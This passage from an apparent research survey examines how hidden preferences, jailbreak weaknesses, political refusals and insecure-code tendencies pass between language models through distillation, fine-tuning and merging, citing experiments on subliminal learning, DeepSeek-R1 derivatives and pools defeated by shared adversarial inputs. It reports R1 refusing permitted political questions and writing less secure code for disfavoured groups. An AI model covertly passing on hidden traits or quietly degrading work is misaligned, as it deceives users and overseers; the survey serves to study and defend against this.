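Transfer occurred in every group, including the Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. In that group, 5,010 runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, there would have been a 95 percent chance of seeing 586 or fewer. A few gains were large, including one of 61.1 points in the same group.

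Shared ancestry therefore strengthens transmission but isn't required for it. The median gain in successful runs fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when the Pythia models shared neither property. A model trained on data from a different lineage is much less likely to pick up a hidden preference this way, but it still can.

"Starting weights" in the table means the random numbers from which pretraining began. The derivation has a stricter condition, that teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same pretrained base model. Only the same-model rows meet it, and in both families they are far ahead of the rest. Sharing the random starting weights helped in Pythia, but among the DataDecide models it gave no advantage over sharing neither starting weights nor corpus. As in the jailbreak experiment, sharing the trained weights mattered most.

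Further training can make models in a lineage diverge, but this doesn't necessarily stop traits from passing between them. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different points in one Pythia run. Numbers generated by teachers built on the step 85,000 checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, so a trait that fails to pass between two copies of a model may still pass to related models.

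### What the Pythia results leave open

Tang and colleagues studied only base models. They tested preferences for animals and, in fewer runs, trees and colours. Their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Weaker transfer was detectable much earlier in training, and the DataDecide students hardly deteriorated.

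The signal may also depend more on number frequencies in Pythia than in larger models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference, but students in the DataDecide suite acquired only 5 to 36 percent. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across responses greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. A signal that depends on frequencies might transfer between different models more easily than one that depends on exact sequences, but Tang and colleagues ran the random-number test only within models.

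In another method, the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Anyone with a model's weights can obtain these probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher built on a different model had more effect than one built on the student's own base model.

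These results are weaker evidence of hidden signals, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when the text mentions no animals. When the researchers used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens and excluded animal names, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some still passed between copies of the same model. The distinction may matter little to a developer who distils a model using the unfiltered probabilities, since the student acquires the preference whether or not the signal is hidden.

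### Numbers in larger models

In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, number sequences still pass on traits far better between models of the same family. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, told a Qwen2.5 model that it loved cats and had it write a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

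Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they exchanged numbers between Qwen and OLMo models. They tested cats, dogs and tigers in both directions, and the largest rise over the untrained student was 1.3 points. The Llama result suggests a small effect can exist between some families, but each setting had only one full-size run.

Even copies of the same model don't always pass traits on. Feng and colleagues trained a student on about 26,000 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named cats 3 percent of the time when they trained all its weights and 87 percent when they trained only a very small adapter. Training all the weights also passed on the preference when they used much more data, although a preference for dogs needed a million examples. Many people adapt open models with small adapters because they are cheap, so passing on traits this way is a realistic risk,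 at least for simple preferences.

More complicated traits are harder for a prompted teacher to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that a prompted teacher passed on simple preferences in only one of four models and failed to pass on the phrase "AI is superior to humans". That failure is weak evidence about fine-tuned teachers like the ones Cloud and colleagues used for misalignment.

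The student may also acquire a trait other than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers built on the same model and checked how much each of 30 possible answers gained. In 75 percent of cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a related fault in the student.

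### Ordinary text crosses families more easily

Most distillation uses ordinary text, which can carry meaning that lists of numbers can't. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday questions briefly while expressing a hidden love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers containing telltale words, then told GPT-5-mini which preference to look for and had it check each remaining answer three times. They discarded an answer if any check raised the slightest suspicion.

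Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models trained on the remaining answers all began to name the target as a favourite. The Gemma model that had written the answers was about as susceptible as the Qwen model. Models trained on clean answers did not acquire the preferences.

Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly subliminal, because the text retains faint associations with the target. When asked for a colour that describes joy, the teacher with a preference for Catholicism answered gold, and the one with a preference for the United Kingdom answered cornflower blue. The students' mistakes also suggest that the preference was transmitted through the text's meaning. Some models trained on the Stalin answers preferred Lenin, and stricter filtering of the Catholicism answers led to a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy.

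Feng and colleagues found more of these traces in the Catholicism data from a follow-up project, where about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new data and filtered it with a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, students still showed the effect but named Catholicism about half as often. The test had one run per setting.

A trait probably passes between model families only if the training text carries some of its meaning. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions that involved no counting. Another copy of the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron model trained on them did not, scoring 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for its control. Skill at counting letters, unlike a love of Catholicism, has no obvious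 vocabulary that a model from another family could learn from.

This difference affects who can detect a problem. A checker from another lineage may notice a preference that depends on meaning, because it has learned similar associations. One reader of Draganov and colleagues' post gave Claude Opus 4.5 samples from the five datasets, leaving out the most obvious examples. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed the other two. The same checker might find nothing in numbers whose signal depends on accidents in one model's weights. Such numbers are most dangerous to that model's relatives, so a developer who trains one derivative of a base model on data from another can't rely on a filter to remove hidden traits.

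A model can influence another lineage without writing any of its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with existing questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model scores each pair of answers by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" would shift the model towards the preferred one, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. This method does transfer traits to students built on different models. The researchers chose the data to pass on a trait, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen by accident when developers in several lineages use the same model to filter their data.

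## DeepSeek-R1 and the weaknesses its descendants share

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has passed on its behaviour to other models through both its weights and its outputs. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. It has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to the company's statements in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

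Perplexity, an American AI search company, made R1 1776 by altering R1's weights, so the model is a derivative of R1. DeepSeek made the six R1-Distill models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Each in effect derives from both R1 and the Qwen or Llama model that supplied its weights.

### Political refusals in R1

R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics, even when people run it on their own machines. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. Without such a filter, a collection can include many prompts that other models also refuse. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an older public set of prompts on Chinese topics, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves.

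In 97 percent of the 10,030 cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. In the rest it refused outright. The researchers had chosen these prompts because R1 censored them, so they couldn't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

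DeepSeek-V3, an assistant that DeepSeek built on the same base model, censored only 13.4 percent of the 10,030 prompts. Most of R1's censorship therefore probably comes from its post-training. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers used V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, and a hosting company can change how a model behaves. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions about China diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

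### What Perplexity changed and what remained

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, about a month after R1. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues tested the new model on all 10,030 of their prompts and found no censorship. Perplexity also reports in its description of the model, *R1 1776*, that it matched R1 on tests of maths and reasoning.

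Microsoft later made its own derivative of R1 and compared all three models in Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers addressed those questions, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that produced harmful answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Maths problems in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
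| Maths problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

R1 1776 kept R1's weak protection against harmful requests. It gave harmful answers slightly more often than R1, but the difference is about 13 of the 320 requests and may be due to chance. Perplexity's training also seems to have made the model worse at maths in Chinese, which a test in English would have missed. Microsoft had an interest in its own model doing well, but Naseh and colleagues also found that Perplexity had removed nearly all the political refusals.

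Microsoft roughly halved the rate of harmful answers by adding about 110,000 safety examples from Tülu 3, which also supplied the safety data for the 150-model jailbreak experiment. In that experiment, safety data strongly affected which prompts the models failed on. So if many developers repair their models with the same public examples, each model may become safer, but the failures that remain may be more alike across models.

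Perplexity's repair also partly failed in a quantized model. The company had applied it to R1-Distill-Llama-70B as well as to R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that this smaller model answered political questions at full precision, but an 8-bit quantized copy refused ten groups of topics that the original discussed. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving the quantized one to customers. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

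The further training had apparently weakened the refusals without removing their cause, so small rounding errors in the weights brought them back. Perplexity's page on Hugging Face lists 12 quantized copies of the large R1 1776 model. These copies may not censor as the smaller model did, but their users can't rely on tests of the unquantized original to rule that out.

### Whether the R1-Distill models inherited the refusals

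The evidence on the R1-Distill models conflicts. Naseh and colleagues gave all six models the same 10,030 prompts and found that each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of its responses. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest rate, with about 15 censored responses. But Rager and colleagues found that this same model refused to discuss topics such as protests, human rights and the status of Taiwan, all of which the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model discussed.

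The two groups measured different things. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, most of them from Reddit and Twitter. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model would refuse, had the model write six requests about each one, and counted the topic as refused if at least half of them failed. A search is better at finding rare refusals, but that can't explain the whole gap, because requests about the topics they counted failed at least half the time.

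Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily refusals can spread through distillation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored its responses to 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, that rose to 95.5 percent, and its scores on maths and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other topics that are sensitive in China.

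Distillation can therefore pass on a refusal very efficiently, but only if the training examples contain it. Rager and colleagues note that DeepSeek's training focused on logic, reasoning and code. If the R1-Distill data included few political questions, the student models would have had little chance to learn R1's answers to them. This would fit the low rates Naseh and colleagues measured. They suspect a few censored examples were accidentally included in the data.

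Tests of political bias are less informative. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored six models, three from DeepSeek and three from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had the highest average bias. The paper did not score the original Llama model, so its results can't show whether the distilled model's bias came from R1.

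### Insecure code

Users may be less likely to notice a security hole in code than a refusal. The security company CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks and added details about the customer that had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable without these details, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

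CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and collected 250 responses for each. The 8-percentage-point increase for Tibet is about three times the random error expected with that many responses. Still, the most striking of 121 results usually overstates the true effect. The company also used a language model to grade the code, and that model was right about 91 percent of the time when checked against a human.

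CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated tasks. If so, DeepSeek might not have known about the flaw.

CrowdStrike also tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B and found much the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. This is the best evidence that a flaw in R1 reached a model with different weights, but it isn't conclusive because CrowdStrike published no separate figures for the distilled model. It also didn't name the Western models in its comparison, so readers can't tell whether the original Llama model would have reacted to the same words. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since R1 and the distilled model were trained from different base models.

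### Repairing a flaw after release

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses in a pretrained model carry over to its fine-tuned versions more than to unrelated models. Nobody can recall released weights, so a flaw in a popular base model can persist after it is discovered. If the original developer releases a corrected version, that doesn't fix the models others have already built. The owner of each derivative has to learn about the flaw, check whether the derivative has it, and either repair the weights or repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base.

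Hugging Face lists 285 fine-tunes of R1, including R1 1776, which has 11 fine-tunes of its own. Those 11 inherit Perplexity's repair, but probably also the damage to R1 1776's Chinese maths. The other fine-tunes of R1 don't get the repair unless their owners make a similar one. Some owners will have no reason to, and others may have abandoned models that people still use.

Companies that host a model can add protection without changing its weights. In *DeepSeek R1 0528*, its description of an updated R1 on Azure, Microsoft warns that R1 is more likely than other models to produce harmful content and advises customers to add a content filter. Such a filter may block a dangerous answer but is unlikely to catch a subtle mistake in a payment system. It also protects only the people who use that host.

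Open weights made a quick repair possible because Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission. Customers of a closed model would have had to wait for its developer. But Perplexity and Microsoft were repairing a flaw that newspapers had already reported. CrowdStrike published its findings on insecure code ten months after R1's release, and neither company mentions testing for that problem in the description of its derivative.

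### Counting the inputs that defeat a group of models

The R1 cases show flaws passing from one model to another, but they don't show how exposed a whole population becomes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a way to measure this in October 2026. Their measure counts how many different inputs someone would need to defeat a chosen share of a group, or pool, of models:

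systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

Here M is the number of models in the pool, and k is the smallest number of inputs that together defeat at least the chosen share of those models. A model counts as defeated if any of the inputs works on it. If no set of inputs can defeat that share, the researchers set the value to 1.

If a pool has ten models and the target is 80 percent, eight models must fail. Suppose one input defeats models 1 to 5, another defeats models 4 to 8, and a third defeats models 9 and 10. No single input defeats eight models, but the first two together do, so k is 2 and the pool's systemic robustness is 2/10, or 0.2. If the target were all ten models, all three inputs would be needed and the robustness would be 0.3.

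In two other pools of ten models, each model has exactly one input that defeats it. In the first pool, the same input defeats every model, so the systemic robustness is 0.1 at the 80 percent target. In the second, a different input defeats each model, so the systemic robustness is 0.8. Testing the models one at a time would find no difference between the pools, because each model has one weakness in both.

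Systemic robustness describes what a determined attacker could do, whereas the effective number describes average errors. The lowest possible systemic robustness is 1/M, where M is the number of models in the pool, so a score of 0.17 is the worst possible for six models but not for eight. Scores for pools of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Finding the true value of k would mean checking every combination of possible inputs, which is impractical. The researchers instead searched for one input that defeated as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. They proved a limit on how wasteful this procedure can be:

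inputs used ≤ (1 + ln(t) / a) × k

Here t is the number of models that must fail, and a is the quality of the search. If a is 1, each search finds the input that defeats the most remaining models. If a is 0.5, each search finds an input that defeats at least half as many. With t = 8, the procedure uses at most about 3.1 times the smallest possible number of inputs when a = 1, and about 5.2 times when a = 0.5. Nobody can observe a in practice, so the theorem doesn't establish how accurate a particular estimate is. Any error makes the estimate too high, so a pool may be less robust than it appears.

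### Results for handwritten digits

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They trained three pools of 20 networks. The networks in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second pool also differed in their training examples and settings, and those in the most diverse pool differed in design as well.

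The most diverse pool had much higher systemic robustness than the other two, and it kept its lead when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. Its networks were also the most accurate, averaging 99.2 percent compared with 98.0 and 98.3 percent for the other pools, so some of the advantage may come from better individual models. The result fits the jailbreak experiment with 150 language models, where models that differed only in their seed still shared most of their failures.

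The researchers then trained the 20 most diverse networks on 240,000 further images, using labels from one teacher network. Far fewer distinct inputs were then enough to defeat 85 percent of the pool, although each network remained about as robust individually. But all 20 had also learned from the same images. A comparison pool trained on those images with correct labels, or with labels from 20 different teachers, would have shown how much the shared teacher mattered.

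### Pools trained on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude

For language models, the researchers used 100 harmful requests and counted a model as defeated if a classifier judged its answer harmful. The medium pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large pool had eight models from five developers. The researchers tested each pool in its original form, after training on R1's outputs, and after further training on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

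| Pool | Models that must fail | Original | After R1 | After R1, then Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6 of 6 | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Medium | 3 of 6 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| Large | 8 of 8 | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Large | 6 of 8 | 0.438 | 0.303 | 0.279 |
| Large | 4 of 8 | 0.255 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

Systemic robustness fell at every step. The average number of inputs needed to defeat all eight models in the large pool fell from 5.4 to 3.8. In the medium pool, the average fell from 3.3 to 1.7. By the end, one input was nearly always enough to defeat half of the medium pool, since its score of 0.168 was almost the minimum of 0.167.

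In the medium pool, training on R1's outputs lowered the score for defeating all the models by about 6 percent, and later training on Claude's outputs lowered the remaining score by 44 percent. In the large pool, R1's outputs lowered it by 25 percent and Claude's by a further 6 percent. These figures can't show which teacher is riskier, because the training on Claude's outputs always came second.

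The medium pool may have changed little after R1 because its original models already rarely refused requests. The appendix describes a pool of the same composition whose original models were base models without safety training.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training regardless of which model is the teacher, which could also explain the falling scores. The researchers partly addressed this possibility with a third pool of ten small models. After training on R1's outputs, the pool's systemic robustness at the 85 percent target fell by 15.0 percent, while the average robustness of its individual models fell by 5.3 percent. Systemic robustness also fell earlier in training. The weakening of individual models therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole decline, though the two percentages measure different quantities and need not change at the same rate.

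A stronger test would compare these pools with others whose members had each learned from a different teacher for the same length of time. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that pools became easier to defeat with few inputs after training on common outputs, but not that the common teacher was the cause. The trend held when the researchers used other methods to search for inputs.

The researchers also examined eight models that independent developers had trained on outputs attributed to an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.5. This is closer to how distillation spreads in practice, but the comparison is weaker than the one with Opus 4.6 because they chose the worst cases separately for the original and the distilled models.

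### Distillation between developers in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had used those exchanges to improve their own models. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

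If the figure is right, the total is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to make the R1-Distill models, though some exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic objected to the breach of its terms but called distillation itself a widely used and legitimate method. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

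Training on another model's outputs is harder to see. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its Nemotron models. Nemotron 3 has its own pretraining run, so it counts as a separate lineage from DeepSeek. Yet a Nemotron model and an R1-Distill model may both have learned habits from DeepSeek's outputs, even though they share no weights with each other or with DeepSeek's models.

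The same problem affects government purchasing. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's models. Brand and Lambert point out that it is unclear whether the order covers fine-tuned versions or models such as Nemotron that learned from DeepSeek's outputs. If it covers only DeepSeek's own models, an agency could still buy a derivative with the same flaws. Applying it to every model that learned from DeepSeek would require training records that developers seldom publish.

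Some developers now present training without distillation as an advantage. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) states that the company trained the model from scratch, without outputs from other companies' models, and argues that an imitator is "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher". Microsoft was selling the model when it made this argument, and it published no test of whether MAI Thinking 1 fails on different inputs than its competitors do.

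A developer that avoids deliberate distillation may still train on public datasets that contain other models' answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this, and comparing weights would not reveal a shared teacher, so nobody can say with confidence how many of today's separately pretrained models were trained on the same model's answers.

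## Merged models: combining fine-tuned versions of one base

Merging makes a new model from the weights of existing ones without further training. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool that can merge language models even on a laptop without a GPU. By 2024, people had used the tool to make thousands of merged models.

A merge has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit into a family tree. Laufer and colleagues therefore left merges out of their comparison of related models on Hugging Face. They found merges "considerably more rare" than other derivatives but gave no total. They also suggest that if merging becomes more popular, it could connect nearly all the models on the site into one family.

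### Adding up the changes

The simplest general method, task arithmetic, treats fine-tuning as a list of changes to the base model. Let W₀ be the base model's weights and Wᵢ the weights of one fine-tuned version. Subtracting gives that version's change, dᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀. Whoever makes the merge multiplies each change by a chosen scale, aᵢ, and adds the results to the base:

merged weights = W₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

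Suppose a base model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0). A version fine-tuned for maths has weights (1.4, 1.8), and one fine-tuned for coding has (1.2, 2.6). Their changes from the base are (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). If both changes are scaled by 0.5, the total change is (0.3, 0.2) and the merged model has weights (1.3, 2.2), the average of the two versions. If both are scaled by 1, the merged weights are (1.6, 2.4). A negative scale subtracts a change, which people use to remove an unwanted skill or habit.

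Maths training lowered the second weight and coding training raised it, so the two changes conflict. TIES, a method from 2023, handles such conflicts by keeping only the largest changes in each model and then discarding any that go against the prevailing direction for that weight. Here it would drop the −0.2 and keep the 0.6. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes, so that fewer of them conflict, and enlarges the rest to compensate, doubling them if it deletes half.

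These refinements don't always help. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen models and merged random groups of them. Across 16 standard tests, task arithmetic eventually beat the base and every parent, but usually by less than 1 percent. TIES merges scored about the same as the base. But the researchers had scaled the TIES changes down to a tenth of their size, which would keep a merge close to the base however good the method is.

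### Why merging needs a common ancestor

A model's loss, L, measures how wrong its predictions are. To find out whether two models, A and B, can be merged, researchers blend their weights in every proportion and check how far the loss rises above what the originals would lead them to expect. The largest rise is the loss barrier:

barrier = maximum over t of L(tA + (1 − t)B) − [tL(A) + (1 − t)L(B)]

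Here t runs from 0 (all B) to 1 (all A). If the barrier is close to zero, averaging the models is safe.

Two equally good networks can have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute a number's absolute value, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't, and the network adds the two outputs. Network A has weights (1, −1), so its first unit handles positive inputs and its second handles negative ones. Network B has weights (−1, 1), which puts the same units in the opposite order and gives the same correct answers. But averaging their weights gives (0, 0), and that network outputs 0 for every input. If the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 3 and −3, A and B both have a loss of 0 while their average has a loss of 9, so the barrier is 9.

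Swapping B's two units would make it identical to A and remove the barrier. In real networks, units from separate training runs end up in unrelated orders, and the right order is much harder to find. Even ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of mismatched neuron order. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that every fine-tuned copy starts with its base model's order and tends to keep it. The copies also stay fairly close together, which matters because, under a standard assumption about how smoothly the loss varies, averaging two models raises the loss by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* that the loss barriers between fine-tunes of Qwen3.5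 grew as training went on but stayed moderate even after five times the ideal amount of training. They trained only small adapters, which limits how far a model can move.

To be merged, two networks need only share enough of their training, not a finished base model. *Model Merging*, a tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained one network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies separately. If the network had trained long enough before it was copied, there was almost no barrier between the copies. This fits the experiments on jailbreaks and subliminal learning, in which sharing trained weights generally mattered much more than sharing random starting weights.

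*MergeBench* (2025) points out that some models with the same base still can't be merged in practice because their developers changed the vocabulary or the architecture.

### Aligning separately trained networks

Researchers have tried to merge separately trained networks by first reordering one network's units to match the other's. This works mainly in wide networks, which have many more units per layer than normal. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods had to make ResNet-20, a standard image network, 32 times wider before reordering removed most of the barrier.

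They then found that networks this wide hardly need their units matched before averaging. Averaging two of the widened ResNet-20 networks directly produced a network 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, while matching the units first produced one 5.1 points less accurate. The merged network is wide enough to run both sets of calculations side by side, so it behaves much like two networks voting.

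*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) presents a newer method that needs less extra width. It reorders neurons to stop the two networks' calculations from interfering, rather than to make their weights similar. This made it possible to combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing.

These networks classify small images. Language models are harder to align because, as Raffel and colleagues note, their design allows other rearrangements besides reordering units. Merging is therefore still mostly a way to recombine models from one lineage, and it adds no new lineage. This also makes Laufer and colleagues' single enormous family less likely, at least for language models. If a merge connects two family trees that looked separate, the trees most likely had the same base and someone left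 out a tag.

### How averaging pulls models back towards the base

Suppose someone averages k fine-tuned models whose changes all have the same length, s, and point in unrelated directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of any two changes is close to zero. The squared length of the average change is then

|d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ|² / k² = ks² / k² = s² / k

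The merged model's distance from the base is the square root of this, s/√k, so a merge of four models is half as far from the base as each of its parents.

Real fine-tunes are not perfectly unrelated. If the cosine of the angle between any two changes is ρ, the distance becomes

s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

This is s divided by the square root of the effective number from the first section, with ρ in place of r. In the study of parents and children on Hugging Face, the cosine between the changes in two fine-tunes of one base averaged only 0.023, so the simple formula is a good approximation for small merges.

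| Models averaged | Distance from base, unrelated changes | Distance from base, cosine of 0.023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Averaging k parent models keeps a change at full size if it is identical in every parent, but shrinks a change found in only one parent to 1/k of its size. Averaging therefore weakens each parent's distinctive traits and preserves the traits they share, including flaws.

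Merges can also resemble each other far more than their parents do. If two merges each average k models and have m parents in common, the cosine similarity between their changes from the base is m/k, even when all the parents' changes are unrelated. Two four-model merges that share three parents have a similarity of 0.75. Thousands of merges made from a few dozen popular models could therefore vary less than the originals do.

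Larger scaling factors can cancel the pull towards the base. Adding twelve unrelated changes in full, as Hitit and colleagues did with task arithmetic, puts the merged model about 3.5 times as far from the base as each parent. But rescaling changes how far a merge moves from the base, not its direction, so if two merges shared three of their four parents, their changes from the base would still have a cosine similarity of 0.75.

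Another method, Model Stock, instead moves the average further back towards the base when the parents' changes point in different directions. With twelve parents and a cosine of 0.023 between their changes, its formula would leave the merge about 7 percent as far from the base as each parent is. In Hitit and colleagues' tests, Model Stock merges stayed very close to the base in both weights and scores.

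The distance between two models' weights is only a rough guide to how differently they behave, because a small change to certain weights can alter behaviour a lot.

### Skills that no parent had

One argument that merging adds variety is that a merged model can do things its parents can't. Goddard and colleagues averaged Meditron-7B, a medical version of Llama 2, with Meta's assistant version. The merge beat both parents on all six tests they report, three medical and three general. It answered 75.6 percent of questions about medical research correctly, against 71.4 percent for Meditron and 73.4 percent for the assistant. On the other five tests, it beat the better parent by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The researchers were promoting their own tool, but if merging only diluted the parents' skills, a plain average would be unlikely to beat both.

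In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI automated the search for good merges. Its method, evolutionary merging, generates many merging recipes, tests the models they produce, and varies and combines the best recipes over many rounds. Some recipes mix the parents' weights, while others keep the weights unchanged and run the calculation through layers from different parents. One resulting model, EvoLLM-JP, merged a Japanese model with models specialised in maths, so it solved maths problems in Japanese much better than its parents. Goddard and colleagues described its performance as state of the art at the time.

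Most of the computation in the search went into testing every candidate. *MERGE³* (2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and can run on a consumer graphics card. It estimates each candidate's score from a small number of questions, using statistical methods developed for school exams. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), reports that this reduced the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50 without making the merges worse. The experiments again transferred maths skills between languages, using 27 models. All were fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, because the method needs parents with a common base.

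A Japanese maths model adds real variety in what models can be used for, particularly for people whose language has few specialised models. It adds much less variety in how models fail, because it still contains the base weights that all its parent models share. The gains from merging also seem to depend on choosing parents with complementary skills, since Hitit and colleagues gained very little when they merged whatever fine-tunes were available.

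### The merges that filled the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on a few public tests. Around the start of 2024, many of the top models were merged models. In *Brainstorming*, a user called xxyyy123 complained that models made by merging and a further round of training now held the top ranks at every size. By March, a tool called automerger was merging pairs of models picked at random from the top 20, according to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* (2024).

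Many of the high scores were suspect. If a model has trained on a test's questions, which is called contamination, its score no longer measures general ability. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, the user rishiraj described how people came to suspect a popular model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, which was a further-trained version of a merge. People had used it in many other merges before its owner deleted it. One participant traced its influence through Marcoro14-7B-slerp and a retrained version of that model to Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, two of the most admired small models of the time.

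Maxime Labonne, who had made automerger and several of these models, was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models. Labonne wanted Hugging Face to flag them all and began rebuilding a "merge pyramid" on cleaner models, but still thought the merges seemed better than uncontaminated models.

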